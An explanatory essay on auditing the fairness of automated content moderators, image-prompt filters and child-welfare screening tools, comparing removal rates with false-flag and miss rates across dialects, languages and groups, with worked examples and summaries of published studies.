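People have a complaint against a moderator when it removes their harmless joke or leaves up a threat that they then have to read, but not when it removes a real threat they posted. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness starts from this idea. If an overseer wrongs people through its mistakes, an auditor should compare its error rates across groups, and removal rates are at best a clue. In legal scholarship, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a version of this view.

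The false-flag rate corresponds to the rejection rate among qualified applicants in hiring. To calculate it, the auditor needs a column that the earlier log lacked.

### The log with a truth column

Suppose that reviewers go back over all 11,000 posts and mark which ones broke the rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 260 | 40 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 240 | 30 |
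| Harmless posts | 9,740 | 960 |
| Harmless posts removed | 60 | 30 |
| False-flag rate | 60 of 9,740 (0.6%) | 30 of 960 (3.1%) |
| Miss rate | 20 of 260 (7.7%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The moderator removes B's posts at twice the rate of A's, but it removes B's harmless posts at five times the rate of A's harmless posts. It also misses a share of B's rule-breaking posts more than three times as large as the share it misses of A's. Half of B's removals are mistakes, compared with a fifth of A's.

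Overall accuracy would hide most of this. The moderator decides 96% of B's posts correctly, but a moderator that removed nothing would also be right about 96% of them. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, warns that models with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of error, so it reports both error rates. The four-fifths rule doesn't help much either, because B's harmless posts stay up 96.9% of the time and A's 99.4%, and the resulting impact ratio of 0.97 passes.

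The gap in false-flag rates is about eight standard errors wide, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. B's miss rate is less certain because it is based on only 40 posts, and its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

### Equal removals, unequal mistakes

Now suppose the moderator removes 30 of group B's 1,000 posts, or 3%, the same rate as for group A. The impact ratio is 1 whether the auditor counts posts removed or posts kept, and the gap is zero standard deviations, so the moderator passes every test that compares only removal rates.

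Reviewers then find that 60 of B's posts broke the rules and that the moderator removed 10 of them. The other 20 posts it removed were harmless.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 3% | 3% |
| False-flag rate | 0.6% | 20 of 940 (2.1%) |
| Miss rate | 7.7% | 50 of 60 (83%) |

A moderator could produce this log if it detected insults in standard English but not in B's dialect, and flagged some of the dialect's greetings as abuse. A company could also produce it by raising the threshold for a dialect its model can't interpret until the removal rates matched. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim call the four-fifths rule a crude test that will often flag the wrong practices and pass others that deserve scrutiny. The equal-removal log deserves scrutiny but would pass.

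An auditor who checked only one kind of error could make a similar mistake. In Sabadin and colleagues' trial, the three guard models flagged the fewest harmless cases in romanised Hindi but also missed the most hate there.

### Why the measures cannot all match

The dispute over which errors to compare became prominent in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both were accurate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two measures had to conflict because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with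 39% of the white defendants.

In the proof, *p* is the base rate (the share of a group's posts that break the rules), *m* is the miss rate, *v* is precision (the share of removals that are correct), and *f* is the false-flag rate.

1. Out of *N* posts, *Np* break the rules, and the moderator removes *Np*(1 − *m*) of them.
2. For every correct removal there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so the moderator wrongly removes *Np*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v* posts.
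3. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) harmless posts gives the false-flag rate:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The original log fits the equation. For group A, the right-hand side is (260/9,740) × (0.20/0.80) × (240/260), or 0.6%. For group B, it is (40/960) × (0.50/0.50) × (30/40), or 3.1%.

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so the false-flag rates must differ whenever the base rates do. The exception is a moderator that never flags a harmless post, because then *f* is zero for everybody. An ordinary moderator has to let at least one of the three measures vary. Keeping the base rates of 2.6% and 4%, suppose that engineers could tune the moderator so that any two of B's measures matched A's:

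| Measures matched to group A | What happens to the other one for group B |
|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | False-flag rate of 1.0%, against 0.6% for A |
| Precision and false-flag rate | Miss rate of 41%, against 7.7% for A |
| Miss rate and false-flag rate | Precision of 86%, against 80% for A |

The middle option is bad because it protects B's harmless authors by leaving up two-fifths of the group's rule-breaking posts. Chouldechova found the same pattern in COMPAS, where matching precision and false-flag rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thinks letting precision differ may be the best choice, at least in some cases.

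For a moderator, that choice does the least damage, since harmless authors in both groups are equally likely to have a post wrongly removed, and the moderator catches the same share of each group's violations. But it would remove 4.3% of B's posts and 3% of A's, an impact ratio of 0.70 on removals, so a moderator with equal error rates would fail the four-fifths rule. If engineers equalized the error rates by giving B's authors their own threshold, the company would again face the problem of disparate treatment.

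### Which errors count, and against whom

Hellman argues that precision and error rates serve different purposes. Precision measures how far a flag should be believed, which is useful to an employee deciding an appeal. Fairness is usually about what to do, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one attacker. A court that convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones would obviously be discriminating. Hellman reasons that striking a different balance between the two kinds of error for different races can also be discrimination.

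Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treats a difference between groups as a sign of possible unfairness that calls for investigation. In the original log, the moderator makes 60 false flags and 20 misses on A's posts, and 30 and 10 on B's, so the ratio is 3 to 1 for both groups even though B has the higher rate of both errors. (The article sometimes uses rates instead of counts, and the ratio of the rates is 0.08 for A and 0.125 for B.) The measure can detect a moderator that trades off false flags against misses differently for each group, but it can fail to detect one that is just worse at reading B's posts.

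On the equal-removal log, the moderator is lenient with B's rule-breakers but not with B's harmless authors, who lose posts at more than three times A's rate. The ratio obscures this difference, because 20 false flags against 50 misses makes the moderator seem lenient with B as a whole. The moderator also fails to protect the people whom the 50 missed posts attack.

The log sorts those misses by the author's group, although the harm falls on the target. To learn whether the 50 posts mostly attacked members of A or of B, an auditor would need another column for the group each post attacks.

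Hellman would leave those targets out of the comparison. The law professor Aziz Huq had argued that a risk score should count as fair or unfair by its total effect on a minority, including crime victims whom the score never rated. Hellman replies that a benefit to other members of a group cannot make up for treating the scored members unfairly. The reply is persuasive about defendants, but harder to apply to a moderator, because protecting people other than the author is the reason for having one. An auditor can accept that protecting B's members from abuse doesn't excuse removing B's jokes, and still report both. (Where a flag brings help, as some school monitors' alerts do, the person who suffers from a miss is the one being watched.)

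### Error gaps without a stricter rule

Critics of error-rate comparisons point out that error rates can differ between groups even when the moderator applies the same standard to everyone. For example, a moderator might give each post either a low or a high score and remove every high-scoring post. In both groups, 1% of low-scoring posts and 80% of high-scoring posts break the rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
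|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring posts | 9,900 | 900 |
| High-scoring posts, all removed | 100 | 100 |
| False-flag rate | 20 of 9,821 (0.2%) | 20 of 911 (2.2%) |
| Miss rate | 99 of 179 (55%) | 9 of 89 (10%) |

Group B's false-flag rate is about eleven times group A's, even though a given score means the same thing for both groups. The whole difference comes from how many of each group's posts look suspicious. Hellman accepts this point and therefore calls an unequal error ratio only suggestive.

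The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that only one of the eleven statistical measures he considers is necessary for fairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. That measure requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the predicted outcome in every group. Lily Hu objects that no imperfect model can meet this condition for every group to which people belong. A score may correspond to the same probability for Black and white authors but to different probabilities for young and old ones.

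Seth Lazar and Jake Stone take the position in this debate that is most useful for an audit. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. This test resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative in disparate impact law. In the example above, the auditor would ask why so many of B's harmless posts score high. If those posts quote abuse to condemn it, a model that recognised quotation might separate them from real attacks, which would shrink the gap without changing the threshold.

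### Who fills in the truth column

All these error rates depend on someone deciding which posts are harmful, and people disagree about that. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 items about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each item, half of the raters belonged to the group it was about, and they disagreed with the other half on 27.5% of the items.

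Overall, outsiders saw toxicity more often than insiders did, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. But in posts about Asian people, they more often overlooked harm that insiders saw. An auditor therefore couldn't apply a single correction to all outsiders' labels. Suvarna and colleagues treat the insiders' verdict as the truth, which is reasonable, though an auditor could choose a different standard.

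Language models generated both the posts and the surrounding conversations in that study, so the 27.5% figure may not apply to real platforms. Most posts on an ordinary site are about everyday topics, and people would disagree about far fewer of them. But the disputed posts are likely to be among those a moderator removes, and a few labels have the most effect there.

Suppose a second panel reviews the 30 harmless posts by group B that the moderator removed in the original log, and decides that 20 of them did break the rules. Changing those 20 labels out of 1,000 lowers B's false-flag rate from 3.1% to 1.1% and raises its precision from 50% to 83%, slightly better than A's.

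People who share a language can also disagree about what is hateful. Native speakers had written or checked the test cases that Sabadin and colleagues used, but French annotators judged 55% of the cases officially labelled harmless to be hateful. All three guard models matched or beat the French annotators at telling hateful cases from harmless ones, mainly because the annotators' verdicts so often differed from the official labels.

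People sometimes disagree about whether a removal was wrong because they disagree about the rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests models against several definitions of unsafe content. One covers posts in which violent or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. A moderator could be right to remove a survivor's account of a massacre under that definition, but the same removal would be a mistake under a rule against attacking people.

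Using another AI to label the posts doesn't avoid the problem. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled 1.25 million comments from online news threads. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it labelled as toxic 18.8% of the comments that people considered acceptable. With the same error rates, it would mark about 1,830 of group A's harmless posts as violations, along with 170 of the 260 real violations. A stronger model would probably agree with the human labels more often, but it would still be copying somebody's judgement.

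Good labels also take a lot of work to collect because harmful posts are rare. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled every post in a set from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. At that rate, an auditor would have to label about 7,400 random posts per group to find 200 harmful ones in each, which is enough to detect a ten-point gap in miss rates.

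### How wrong would the labels have to be?

An auditor can test how much a finding depends on disputed labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The labels recorded whether police had arrested someone again, but some people reoffend without being arrested, and the share may differ by race. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if enough white defendants had reoffended without being arrested to make the real reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under most of the possibilities they considered, the racial gaps in error rates would have been even larger than those ProPublica reported, so biased labels can hide a gap as well as create one.

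The same exercise on the original moderation log shows that reviewer errors could much more easily account for the gap in miss rates than the gap in false-flag rates. For B's false-flag rate to fall to A's, the reviewers would have to be wrong about 25 of the 30 removed posts by group B that they marked harmless, which would be a remarkable failure. But if they had overlooked 60 violations among the 9,680 posts by group A that they marked harmless and the moderator left up, A's miss rate would be 25%, the same as B's. That would be an error rate of only 0.6% in the reviewers' labels for those posts, which is easy to imagine.

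### The case for counting removals anyway

Removal rates can be calculated without deciding which posts should have been removed. If two panels disagree about whether 20 of group B's posts broke the rules, B's removal rate is 6% either way. Anyone with the moderation log and a record of each post's group can check the rate, and a platform can't improve it by hiring reviewers who share its opinions.

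Removal rates can also reveal a bias that doesn't show up in error rates. The moderator that copied its annotators' misreading of a dialect made no errors when judged against their labels, but its removal rates still differed widely between groups.

The defence has a limit, because treating equal removal rates as fair assumes that the groups break the rules equally often. That is a claim about the truth column, made without checking it, and it is false in the original log, where the groups' violation rates are 2.6% and 4%. A removal gap is therefore a reason to collect labels.

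Even with labels in hand, an auditor's result can depend on the choice of measure. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) use COMPAS to warn that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified what fairness requires. An auditor of a moderator could commit in advance to reporting both error rates under each panel's labels. In the original log, B's false-flag rate would be 3.1% on the first panel's labels and 1.1% on the second's, against 0.6% for A. Only the first gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the auditor would have to report that the finding depends on which panel is right about 20 posts.

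## How large the gaps are in automated moderators

Outside researchers rarely see a platform's log, so most audit moderators with test sentences that people have already labelled. They treat those labels as the correct answers, although the labellers may have been biased.

In 2019, for example, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the problem lay in how annotators read the dialect. A follow-up in 2022 found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues, who recount both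 studies, conclude that the same annotators can cause both errors. A moderator trained on their labels will remove too many harmless posts in the dialect and leave up too much abuse aimed at its speakers.

### Dialect and image filters

Some moderators screen users' requests to image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested several of them in *Not Safe for All*, using 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite every prompt in five other varieties of English, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard American English prompt for the same picture.

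NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier that gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.5, had the widest gaps in false flags. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. The last two columns below apply the four-fifths rule to the harmless prompts the filter let through, first against standard English and then against the best-treated variety.

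| Variety of English | False-flag rate | Miss rate | Ratio to standard English | Ratio to Jamaican English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 1.09 | 1.00 |

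The filter blocked twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, yet it passes the four-fifths rule if the auditor compares those two varieties. It let through 2,026 of the 2,400 prompts in standard English and 1,623 in African American English, a ratio of 0.801. It would have failed if it had blocked three more of the African American English prompts. The filter clearly fails for Chicano English, where the ratio is 0.67.

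But the rule compares each variety with the best-treated one, which is Jamaican English. On that comparison, African American English also fails, at 0.74. An auditor who assumes that the standard variety is the best treated would wrongly pass this filter.

The miss rates suggest that speakers of the two worst-treated dialects face different problems. In African American English, the filter blocked about 17 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and 16 points more of the harmful ones, much as if its threshold were lower for that dialect. In Chicano English, it blocked 28 points more of the harmless prompts but less than 5 points more of the harmful ones, so it was much worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

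Other filters behaved differently. LatentGuard, for example, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, caught 37% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52% in African American English. Its false-flag rate was also higher in African American English, at 8.1% compared with 3.8%. Kim and colleagues call the higher catch rate over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

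OpenAI's moderation service almost never blocked a harmless prompt in any language variety, but it caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in dialect. It caught 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. The gap was larger in German, where it caught 31.9% in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian. In Arabic, it caught 27.7% in the standard language and 25.2% in the Egyptian variety. Over a third of the harmful prompts are requests for things like logos, cartoon characters and political figures, which may be why the service caught so few in any variety.

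### The typo control

A filter might misjudge dialect text only because it is unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts. They measured how far each dialect version was from the original prompt in a language model's numerical representation, then added typos to the original until the misspelled version was equally far from it. They repeated this with five sets of typos.

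Typos changed NSFW-T's false-flag rate by less than half a percentage point, while African American English raised it by 16.8 points and Chicano English by 28.2, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain those increases. It does explain much of the change in the other two filters. Typos accounted for 3.1 of the 4.3 points that African American English added to LatentGuard's false-flag rate, and for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of protection that OpenAI's service lost in Jamaican English.

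The control is imperfect because a typo can garble the word a filter looks for. Misspelling words such as "grotesque" in one harmful prompt cut NSFW-T's score from 0.77 to 0.13, although a person would still understand the request.

More importantly, the control tests whether a filter reacts to dialect or to anything unusual, which engineers need to know because the repairs may differ. But under disparate impact doctrine, a company can't subtract the part of a gap that typos would also have caused, and someone who writes in Jamaican English gets the full 4.6 points less protection whatever the cause.

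The weakest part of the study is the dialect, because GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompts and no native speaker checked them. A second language model translated them back into standard English, and automated scorers found that their meaning and harmfulness had hardly changed, but this check can't detect exaggerated dialect. In one prompt, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. If GPT-5.4 used more slang than real speakers do when they ask for a picture, the true gap is smaller than the measured one.

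### Hate speech in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested the five open systems mentioned earlier on two kinds of case. In each language, about 900 cases are harmless but resemble hate, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. About 140 others are implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

Sabadin and Harding's company, Tuteliq, which Kingston advises, develops systems that judge a message by what it does, such as asking a child to keep a secret. The paper argues for that approach over judging messages by their words. None of the five systems is a Tuteliq product, but the company stands to gain if other approaches look bad.

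The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. For each system in each language, the researchers estimated how often it would score a random hateful case above a random harmless one (50% is chance). They compared this with how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same cases, averaging accuracy on hateful cases with accuracy on harmless ones. The system did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models' results in French, discussed earlier.

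The table gives error rates in five of the languages for two guard models, the larger version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
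| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard missed implicit hate nine times as often in romanised Hindi as in English. Its low false-flag rate in romanised Hindi doesn't show fair treatment, because its scores barely distinguished hateful from harmless text. They ranked hateful text above harmless text 54% of the time, compared with 84% in English.

The permutation test described earlier gives similar results across all eleven languages. Qwen3Guard's gap in missed hate between the best- and worst-served languages was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected by chance. The gap in false flags was 11.2 points, slightly less than expected by chance.

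The word list failed in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the script used for printed Hindi, while the test cases are in the Latin letters that many people use online. It matched nothing, so it made no false flags and missed all of the hate. Software can detect hate in romanised Hindi, though. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of it, but also flagged 57.7% of the harmless cases.

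PolyGuard is the clearest example of one group suffering both kinds of error. It flagged a larger share of harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed far more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi, so Arabic speakers would lose more harmless posts and see more abuse.

A larger model helped the worst-served languages little or not at all. Qwen3Guard comes in two sizes, and in nine languages the larger one averaged 81% at ranking cases, compared with 65% for the smaller. In Arabic the score rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it did not improve. A company that upgraded to the larger model would raise its average accuracy but widen the gap between languages.

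These rates don't predict what would happen to everyday posts. The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, and developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots under broad safety rules, not to judge hate speech. The rates also depend on which labels count as a flag. Qwen3Guard can also label a case "controversial", and if that label counted, the smaller version would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

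### Commercial moderation services

A website that doesn't want to build its own moderator can send each comment to a commercial service, which returns a score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives their results for two sets of English text, each half hateful and half harmless. The first set contains long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit, while the hateful posts in the second imply stereotypes without stating them.

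| Service | Explicit: false flags | Explicit: misses | Implicit: false flags | Implicit: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective, made by Google's sister company Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), Perspective's operators have since deprecated it. The table describes the services in 2024, and the others may have changed since then, so the results may not hold for a site that installs one of them today.

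In a third dataset, of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%, compared with 39.1% of harmless statements across the whole dataset. A different threshold would not have fixed this. On a test set in which half the statements were about Jewish people, the service scored hateful text above harmless text 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

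These results are sorted by the group each text is about, while the moderation log in earlier sections was sorted by the author of each post. Anyone can write a harmless comment about Jewish people, though Jewish users probably write more of them than most. But sorting by subject gives a miss rate for abuse aimed at each group, which the log lacked.

Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes and disagreed with some of the labels. Depending on the service, they judged that 7% to 12% of the apparent misses weren't hateful and 2% to 13% of the apparent false flags were hateful. Label errors on this scale can't explain a false-flag rate above 90%, but they could easily explain a gap of a few percentage points between groups.

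Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false flags. They ran five services on about 568,000 pieces of text, including summaries of films and television episodes that had age ratings suitable for teenagers, and divided the false-flag rate for text about each of nine groups by the rate for all the text. (For services that return only scores, they compared typical scores instead.)

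Most groups fared worse than average on at least one service, and the worst-treated group was sometimes a majority. On the text chosen to resemble AI-generated writing, which was mostly plot summaries, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged text about men at five times its overall rate. Claude, Anthropic's general model, did so at three times its overall rate when given moderation instructions. On comments and other short posts, Claude and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, wrongly flagged text about white people most often, at about twice the overall rate or slightly more.

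Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable text about men, while OpenAI's service flagged roughly 15%. OpenAI's service still has the higher ratio, and so looks more damaging, because it flagged so little else.

It is also unclear how much of this is bias. The researchers used crowd-sourced lists to decide which films were about men, and those films may contain more violence. They acknowledge that the plot summaries can't show that the mention of a group caused the flags. An auditor would need to compare films with similar amounts of violence before attributing the flags to the word "man".

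*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four moderation services flagged comments about different groups, without checking which comments were harmful. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps. Its flag rate differed by 13.2 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and those about people of other orientations, and by 7.4 points between comments about men and those about other genders. These are absolute differences, so they don't show which group's comments were flagged more often. They also don't separate bias from differences in how much abuse each set of comments contained.

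By this measure, Google's service looked the fairest of the four, although it had the worst false-flag rates in most of Hartmann and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that it flagged so many comments. A moderator that flagged every comment would have no gap, and the study's model of perfect fairness is a program that flags comments at random. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the gaps grew for Google's service and shrank for Perspective, so a platform could change which service looks fairer by moving the threshold.

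The gaps also depend on the service. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven moderation systems on sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, interest or class than about those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. US employment law doesn't protect people by class or education, so an audit limited to legally protected groups would miss the widest disagreements.

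### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups reclaim slurs against them as terms of pride or affection. A moderator that judges posts by the word alone will remove these friendly posts along with the abuse. Chance and Chang tested this on 300 English posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% were reclaimed uses.

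The study compared the verdicts of four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective with the community's. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every score was below zero, and the best was 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post in the set.

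The moderation systems were no better on the whole than the general models, so a platform can't solve the problem by buying a purpose-built moderator. The systems did best on the slur against women, which is the slur with the most widespread reclaimed use outside the group it targets. This fits the idea that a moderator learns friendly uses only if enough people outside the community repeat them, though the study can't establish the cause.

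Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a system like WildGuard receives only the text. The same sentence could be a greeting from one author and an insult from another, and no moderator could judge both correctly from the text alone. A platform that gave its moderator the conversation or the author's earlier posts might do better, but it would have to collect more information about the people it was trying to protect.

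### Matched pairs and real enforcement

An auditor can test a moderator without settling what counts as harm by changing only the dialect of a text or the group it names. A request for a picture of an unmade bed, for example, is as harmless in Chicano English as in standard English. Hartmann and colleagues used this method alongside their comparison of error rates, because that comparison relies on accurate labels and on each group's posts being equally hard to judge. They swapped terms for minority groups with terms for majority groups in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. On average, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences with the majority term. Sentences with terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the same sentences about white people.

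Matched pairs can isolate a cause in a way that a log can't, but they detect only what the tester varies. Google's service falsely flagged text about Muslims much more often than expected from the swaps. Hartmann and colleagues think it may have reacted to other words that tend to appear in such text, such as "Islam".

A developer can also train a moderator to pass swap tests. OpenAI trained its moderation service on short template phrases similar to those researchers use in these tests. When Proebsting and colleagues tested the service on such phrases, its false-flag rate was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, all except gay and straight people. But on ordinary comments, it wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions at more than twice the overall rate.

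Pairs also can't show how many people a gap affects. Suppose that group B's members write a fifth of their harmless image prompts in African American English and the rest in standard English, while group A's members always use standard English. With NSFW-T's error rates, the filter would block 18.9% of B's harmless prompts and 15.6% of A's. The gap between the groups would be about 3.4 points, a fifth of the gap between the dialects, and the impact ratio would be 0.96, which is close to parity. People in group B who write only in African American English would still have about a third of their harmless prompts blocked.

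Only records of real enforcement include the thresholds a platform has chosen, the posts its users report and the decisions its human reviewers reverse. These records can also reveal failures on a scale that no benchmark measures. Sabadin and colleagues cite two investigations that found such failures. A Facebook-commissioned assessment found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread those posts further.

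An auditor with access to a platform could combine the two methods by drawing harmless posts in a dialect from the log, asking speakers of the dialect to rewrite them in standard English, and running both versions through the moderator. If the moderator flagged 6% of the originals and 4% of the rewrites, the dialect would account for about 2 percentage points of those authors' false-flag rate. The originals would be real posts, in the proportions in which people wrote them.

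## How large the gaps are in monitors of students, children and minors

Employment law treats passing a selection test as a benefit because it brings an applicant closer to the job, so a group with a low pass rate is worse off. A monitor's flag rate for a group doesn't by itself show whether that group is worse off, because a pupil whose message sets off an alert may get a counsellor, a police officer at the door, or both.

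Suppose a school's monitor flags 20 of 1,000 pupils in group A and 40 of 1,000 in group B. The ratio between the two flag rates is 0.5, but the monitor disadvantages group B if flags burden pupils and group A if flags help them. An auditor could report these figures as evidence of discrimination against either group.

The auditor has to find out what happens after the flag to choose between these readings. Suppose counsellors follow up every alert and find eight pupils in danger in each group. Group B then had 32 false alarms to A's 12, and its extra flags identified no more pupils in danger. If the counsellors instead find that 28 of B's 40 flagged pupils were in danger, each group had 12 false alarms, and the extra flags identified pupils who needed help. The auditor would then want to check whether the monitor had missed pupils in group A.

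Even a correct flag can do harm if the school handles it badly, so the auditor also needs to know whether flagged people ended up better off than similar people the monitor did not flag. Researchers have rarely made this comparison, but they have come close with a monitor that screens reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, so the tool doesn't affect those. The tool uses county records, including earlier reports and court and jail histories, to estimate the risk that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts the risk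 into a score from 1 to 20. When a score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to.

Race is not an input. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but roughly half of the neglect reports involve a Black child.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared nearly 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between reports involving Black children and those involving only white children.

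| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Reduction after it |
|---|---|---|
| County investigates | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| County investigates, among similar reports with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| County investigates, among the highest-scoring reports | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| A child leaves home within three months | 3.5 | 1.7 |

These improvements are large, but they come with caveats. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, as the paper discloses. The estimate for removals is significant only at the 10% level. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, and the reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default.

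The gap seems to have narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families. The earlier *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) found a similar pattern at the next stage, where the gap in cases opened for services shrank because more white children had cases opened. Someone who sees investigations as a burden could fairly say that the county distributed the burden more evenly but didn't reduce it for anyone.

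Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at mistakes. They counted a miss when the county didn't investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. They defined a needless investigation in two ways, as one with no removal within six months and as one that substantiated no allegations.

| Share of reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
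| Miss | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigation without a removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigation that substantiated nothing | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

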